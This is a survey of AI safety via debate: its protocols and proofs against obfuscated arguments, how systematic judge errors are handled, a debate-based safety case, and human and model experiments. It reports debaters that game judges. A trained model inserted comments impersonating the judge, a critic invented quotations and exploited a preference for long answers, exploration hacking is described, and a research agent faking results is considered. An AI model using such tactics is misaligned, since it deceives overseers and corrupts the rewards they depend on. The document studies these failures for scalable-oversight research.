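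*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played the debaters and the judge. The researchers had found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, they dealt with ambiguous statements through cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater who made the statement later answers questions about it without knowing which part is in dispute. But a dishonest debater could often still construct an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

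Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that none lie below some number X and none lie above it. Bob can run a fast test that proves factors exist, so he knows that one of Alice's two statements is false, but he can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. Alice can reply that Bob's proof must also contain an error, though she can't say where.

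Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because Bob might persuade the judge that errors in his proof would be much easier to find than factors. They were more worried by debates on physics problems, where they couldn't reliably tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Honest arguments also had many steps, and a mistake in any one could ruin them. In one partly expanded honest argument with around 30 steps, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

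A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. She picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim supports her answer and repeats the process. Either she ends up defending something true, or she collects false assumptions that imply a false answer.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 90% chance of missing the false one, and would have to check 990 to have a 99% chance of finding it. A correct argument of the same length would also pass the 100 checks, and a dishonest opponent could still insist that it contains an error somewhere.

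Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion with an argument that humans can follow step by step, even if the whole argument was impossibly long. They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish a conclusion only if its argument is short enough to search for a flaw, or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong. The evidence from the physics debates consists of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise between AI systems.

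### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need to search an argument that exists only in outline. Alice writes out every step, including each judgment she predicts a human would make. Bob goes through the steps and names one he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step, asking for a human judgment if the step contains one.

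If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T · log T, even when the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. "Doubly efficient" means efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow them to be random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she must leave out studies with clear flaws. For one study, she predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to 75%.

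Alice could still cheat by choosing the random outcomes that suit her. To prevent this, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The result is the fractional part of their sum, which is uniformly random if either number is. An honest opponent can therefore stop Alice from controlling the outcome by choosing their own number uniformly at random.

Small errors can also add up. In an argument with 1,000 judgments, Alice might change the conclusion by shifting each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for the judge to detect. The guarantee therefore needs a limit K on how sensitive the conclusion is. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the conclusion's probability must change by no more than K · δ.

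The number of ratings the judge needs for the disputed step then grows as K² but not with the argument's length. But the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million ratings even at K = 1, so this version is a proof of principle rather than a practical method.

The main restriction is that Alice has to write out an argument that a patient human could check in full. For a large change to a program, she would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in the form an AI system can check but infeasibly long in the form a human can check. If the length of the human version grew as the cube of the length of the system's version, 10,000 steps would become a trillion.

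### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice expand only the part of the argument in dispute, and it doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give these rules:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
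3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check.

Alice earns a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error when she is right about its direction, and is penalized when she is wrong. At the upper levels, the error is the difference between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability implied by those he gave its subclaims. At the bottom, it is the difference between his probability and the judge's verdict.

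Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one that the judge can check and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gains nothing from making an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

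The proof shows that for any given Alice, Bob needs only moderately more computation than she does to find probabilities that she cannot reliably distinguish from the truth. His extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time.

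Bob can also use low probabilities against an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is off by only 0.1 on each subclaim but assigns the true conclusion a probability of zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring Alice's decomposition to be stable. **A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε.** The argument with ten necessary parts has ρ = 10. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so if Bob misjudges the conclusion, an honest Alice can recover her lost reward at the next level.

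The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's own probability of error and allows the errors to occur in any combination. The combination matters because, as in Bob's reply above, each subclaim can be likely true even when they are never all true together.

In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice who has a stable decomposition and can answer all its subclaims receives an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. This minimum is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to the same minimum multiplied by her share of correct answers, plus a small margin. A developer can therefore check whether training has worked by comparing Alice's payoff with a known threshold, without knowing any of the answers.

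The theorem guarantees accuracy only on average over questions. Under one set of conditions, Alice answers more than 95% of them correctly. The questions she gets wrong could all concern the same topic, and there would be no way to tell from the theorem which topic it was.

The result also holds only at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. Alice commits first, and the proof builds a Bob for that particular Alice by repeatedly playing her against herself. When training changes Alice, she may be able to beat the old Bob.

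### Random checks and a ban on fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a stronger guarantee with simpler rules:

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her verdicts must imply her answer under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her verdicts. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
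3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that he calculates from the rule, and Alice has to defend her verdict on it in the same way.
4. After d levels, the judge checks the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her verdict on it was right.

Suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a paper she is wrong about.

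| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest false verdicts if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single false verdict can change the outcome, and Bob would have to check nearly all of them. With a limit of ρ = 4, she loses immediately if she claims fewer than 66 papers.

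The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. For 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of picking an error is at least 1 divided by the sum.

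When Bob picks a false verdict, Alice has to defend something false at the next level, where he again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. A false answer therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. With those values, the chance that Alice defends false answers over n runs without losing is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 293.

A complete three-level tree in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims has 970,299 final subclaims. Over 293 runs, the judge checks 293 final subclaims, and Alice states verdicts on at most 87,021 subclaims. With doubly-efficient debate, the judge would check only one step, but Alice would have to write out the entire tree. The advantage of random checks grows with depth. At six levels, about 18,900 runs replace a search of 941 billion final subclaims.

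When a stable argument exists, training doesn't need the repeated runs. An honest Alice always wins, while a dishonest one wins at most 63 times in 64, so the discrimination index D is at least 1/64 on every such question. As in the analysis of fixed error rates, a positive D is enough to move training in the right direction, but a D this small makes it slow. Using 293 runs for each reward, and counting Alice as the loser if any run exposes her, raises D to at least 0.99.

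Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the other side does. If the claim is true and Alice has a stable decomposition that she can answer correctly, she wins whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, a Bob who follows the rules has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing Alice whatever strategy she uses, so he doesn't need a new strategy each time she changes hers. The guarantee also covers each question separately, so there is no topic on which Alice could always lie safely.

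### True claims that cannot win

The limit on sensitivity excludes some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, it is true, but an honest Alice loses at ρ = 4. Li and colleagues proved that no cleverer set of rules can avoid this cost as long as the judge can only ask for human judgments one at a time. If every division in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a judge who is right with probability 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false needs at least

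(1 − 2ε) · ρ^d

human judgments. At ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 1%, this is 63. At a sensitivity of 50 it is 122,500.

A tree with one level shows why. Suppose exactly 50 papers support the claim, and the judge checks 10 of them. However the judge chooses, at least one paper has at most a 20% chance of being checked. If only that paper were unsound, the claim would be false, but the judge would see no difference at least 80% of the time. The theorem holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, and even if the judge sees the whole tree in advance.

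Rearranging the argument may not reduce its sensitivity. A proof with 1,024 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,024 if Alice presents them all at once. If she repeatedly divides it in half, each division has a sensitivity of only 2, but these multiply over ten levels to 2¹⁰, which is again 1,024. A different kind of evidence can help, because Alice needs only one stable decomposition. For example, a few large trials might strongly support a claim that only a narrow majority of papers support.

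When no stable decomposition exists, the reward can push Alice towards dishonesty. Suppose again that exactly 50 papers support the claim, but that Alice has a stable argument for every true verdict on a single paper, so she can always defend a true verdict. She loses the debate over a false one only if Bob's random checks hit an error at both of the lower levels, which may happen as rarely as one time in 16. In a single run, an honest Alice always loses. If she says that 66 papers support the claim, only 16 of her verdicts are false, and Bob may expose her as rarely as 1.5% of the time. If she gives the wrong answer and says that 66 papers do not support the claim, 17 verdicts are false, and he may expose her as rarely as 1.6% of the time. Training on single runs would therefore reward exaggeration and give her almost no reason to prefer the right answer. With 293 runs for each reward, she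 nearly always loses with all three options, so the reward hardly distinguishes between them.

Irving and colleagues suggested that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. That could give Alice an honest way to win on questions that are too hard to settle, although the judge would have to identify those questions correctly. If debaters could win too easily by admitting ignorance, no debate would produce an answer.

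The lower bound also depends on treating human judgment as a black box, which answers questions but reveals nothing about how it reaches its answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs by a single AI system with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one of its methods relies on a robustness condition related to stability, and another on human judgments that follow a simple algebraic pattern. Classical proof systems gain much of their power from opening the black box, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible with a person, since it would essentially mean reading the code that produces the person's judgments.

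## Debate before judges who make systematic mistakes

The arguments for debate assume that the judge gets the last question right, or at least makes only random mistakes on it. Random mistakes average out over repeated judgments, as they did for other evaluators, and they give Alice no reason to steer the debate towards a particular question.

Now suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of questions and gives the same wrong verdict every time. Alice wants to defend a false answer and can argue for it in 200 ways, each of which comes down to a different final question. If the judge's mistakes fall independently, the chance that at least one of those questions is among them is

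1 − 0.99^200 = 87%.

If Alice learns to find such questions, she wins 87% of the debates in which she defends a false answer. The judge still answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly, but gets 87% of the questions that end these debates wrong. Alice's chance of winning would stay below 5% only if the judge erred on no more than one question in 3,900.

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might exploit a bug in the software that runs the debate. It added that bribes and threats can work even if the debater can't carry them out, as long as the judge believes them.

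### The judge as an oracle with unknown faults

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the human judge as a black-box oracle H: X → ΔY, which maps each question in X to a probability distribution over the answers in Y. A computation M works through the whole tree of arguments and queries H at the ends of the branches. M would take far too long to run, so debate follows one branch instead.

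The theory then assumes that M(H), the result of running M with this human, is safe. This requires M to query H often enough to cope with random errors and to find different questions that avoid systematic ones. Irving considers this a strong assumption. A developer is more likely to have a computation that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, but is unsafe with real people.

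He therefore assumes that the human, H, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. He also changes the debate so that Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions under μ. Whenever the debate consults the human on a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice claims, as in the earlier example, that at least 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the judge answers one question about each paper. If only 49 papers support it, ten mistaken answers can raise the judge's count to 59, but Bob can correct all ten, so Alice loses.

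This protection also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If 60 papers support the conclusion, the judge may wrongly reject ten of them and Bob may overturn ten more, which leaves her with 40. She is certain to win only if at least 70 papers support it. Like the limit on sensitivity in the previous section, the rule rejects true claims with fragile support along with false ones.

Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on a fraction ε of questions. He is less sure about debaters with realistic limits, who can consider only sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

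The choice of μ causes more trouble. If μ describes the questions people normally face, trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that make up less than ε of that distribution. The judge could then be wrong about all of these without violating the assumption. μ could instead describe the final questions that trained debaters produce, which a developer can observe, but people would then have to be reliable on those questions. In the example with 200 final questions, ε would have to be 87%, and Bob could overwrite nearly every answer.

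Bob's rule would also be too large to write down, because it must cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Each time the debate needs the human's answer to a question, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether to reject that answer. Cliff is tested on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. He would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to spread that work over the course of the debate.

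### Choosing the tolerated error rate

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger teams more expertise and more time. If they also know μ, which he calls hard, they can use those answers to estimate ε. Alternatively, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it a little. He concedes that this "isn't amazing", because it finds the most protection they can have while the system still makes progress, which may be less than they need.

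Wei Dai also described a case in which Alice can hardly ever win. The human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. He can do the same to the answers about the 99 papers if μ covers a million questions instead of 1,000, because an ε of 1% then lets him overwrite 10,000 answers.

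Irving's reply doesn't cover this case. Confining μ to questions close to the dispute would limit Bob's power, but the developer would then need to know how often people are wrong about those questions.

### From the game to honest answers

Even a perfect judge would not be enough, because training also has to produce debaters who play the game well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The paper uses "honesty" to mean giving correct answers.

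They need training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. At any such equilibrium, the system must also be wrong on only a small share of questions. These requirements depend on the following premises:

| Premise | What could make it fail | Evidence the sketch proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play at equilibrium | Good play takes too much computation | A proof for the chosen protocol |
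| Training has settled | More training would still change the debaters | Diminishing returns from further training |
| It has settled on the global equilibrium | Training gets stuck, or the debaters avoid trying some strategies | No robust method yet |
| Debate gives nearly the same result as the full tree of arguments | Obfuscated arguments | A proof for the chosen protocol |
| The full tree leads to the truth | Some truths have no step-by-step argument, or a word changes meaning between subclaims | Theoretical arguments |
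| Human judgments have limited systematic error | Biases that nobody has noticed | Trial debates, some with known answers |
| The model that stands in for human judges copies them well | It misrepresents them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters | Tests showing that it lacks the ability |
| Small errors don't change the result | The argument is unstable | None yet |

The third row includes exploration hacking, in which a system avoids high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning it. Its training would appear to have converged to an outside observer. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a safeguard a major gap, and they expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

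The case for using the system needs two further claims. Training must continue during use so that the error rate doesn't drift upwards, and a few errors must not be able to cause serious harm in the setting where the system is used. Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

### Early experiments with hidden and visible evidence

Most experiments have tested whether judges are right more often after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), skilled human debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Judges were right more often after debate than after consultancy, where 52% of their mistakes involved failing to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

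The mistakes in debate were different. In 29% of them, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge had, and in 25% the judge ended the debate after one round. In 46%, the honest debater could have made better use of the story. These categories overlap.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and again hid the text from the judges. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Most wrong verdicts in debate came from mistakes by the honest debater, mainly a bad choice of quotations. The result supports the premise that truth is easier to defend. However, the setting was close to Milgrom and Roberts's, where an opponent can supply evidence that the judge lacks. The experiment doesn't test whether a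 judge who already has all the evidence can follow a difficult argument.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included such tasks, among them mathematics, code and logic. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The paper also examined 24 debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve were on logic problems, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them, often even though the losing debater had pointed out the real flaw. The other 12 were on a test of common misconceptions, and in six of them the dishonest debater won by interpreting an ambiguous question in its own favor.

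These failures concern the premise about the judge's last step. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the general point that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that would explain the mixed results. In their experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge who can see the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline omits the critic. The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones.

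| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own after reading a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, which Elasky and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

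Where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while its false negative rate stayed about the same, so D rose by roughly as much. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The experiment tests whether a critic can improve the reward on answers that models already give, not what happens when training rewards the proposer and the critic for winning.

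A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the judge found the real flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, code and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts have marked the errors. Some of the code examples come with arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. Researchers could use such data to test whether critics win by exposing real mistakes or by inventing plausible ones. The paper tests how well single models find errors and runs no debates.

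### Judges who already have an opinion

People often bring their own knowledge to an experiment, which can make an oversight method look better than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, conversations that led to a correct answer were shorter (4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6), and people did best when they didn't consult the model at all. They may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't.

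Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of questions, regardless of what the person knows. If the person trusts the model on the rest, they get 79% right, 9 points more than the model alone, without evaluating any arguments. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy adds only 0.3 points to the model's accuracy. The reanalysis concerns conversation rather than debate, and a second task, on long stories that people had no time to read in full, did not show the same pattern.

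In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with a model's help. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it scored 69%, and those who also saw a one-turn debate between the two answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

In their main experiment, which involved no debate, 106 people received GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes to research each answer online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People scored 74%, or 73% if they also received the model's suggestions on what to check. **On average, they were more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong.** Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This is direct evidence of systematic human error, but an opponent in a debate might have supplied the contradiction they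 failed to find.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, in three turns each. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The researchers divided the 507 participants among several procedures. Those who judged a debate alone improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those in consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

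The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but these percentages match just 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. Judges who replaced their first opinion with a coin toss would have risen to about 50%, and with so few judges, 57.6% isn't clearly better than that. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones.

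Debate was less reliable with models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate, but panels made up of one model did not improve. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the source of the gain is uncertain.

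These results are evidence about the premise that human error is limited, but they don't test the worst case, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims that the judges would misjudge.

### Training by debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. The trained model learned to play both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share.

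| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Bob's effect after the peak matters more than the two-point difference, because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when to stop training. Without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge got steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge distinguished correct from incorrect solutions about as well as before.

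Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept him from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

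The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge, although both sides resorted to capital letters and bold type. In another test, Bob was rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whichever side it favored. He improved only slowly, even though he could learn to classify solutions accurately himself, so the main obstacle appears to have been the judge rather than Bob's knowledge.

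Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Win rates were fairly steady after about 40% of training, with no clear cycling. This suggests that training had settled, but not necessarily at an equilibrium, because either side might still have had a better strategy that it never tried.

With debate training, Alice also soon ignored an instruction to give wrong answers and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since the misbehavior came from a prompt rather than earlier training. They did not test a system that deliberately holds back strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Their debates also had no tree of subclaims. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, which could require solving the problem, so the experiment did not test whether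 debate can reduce a hard question to one the judge can answer.
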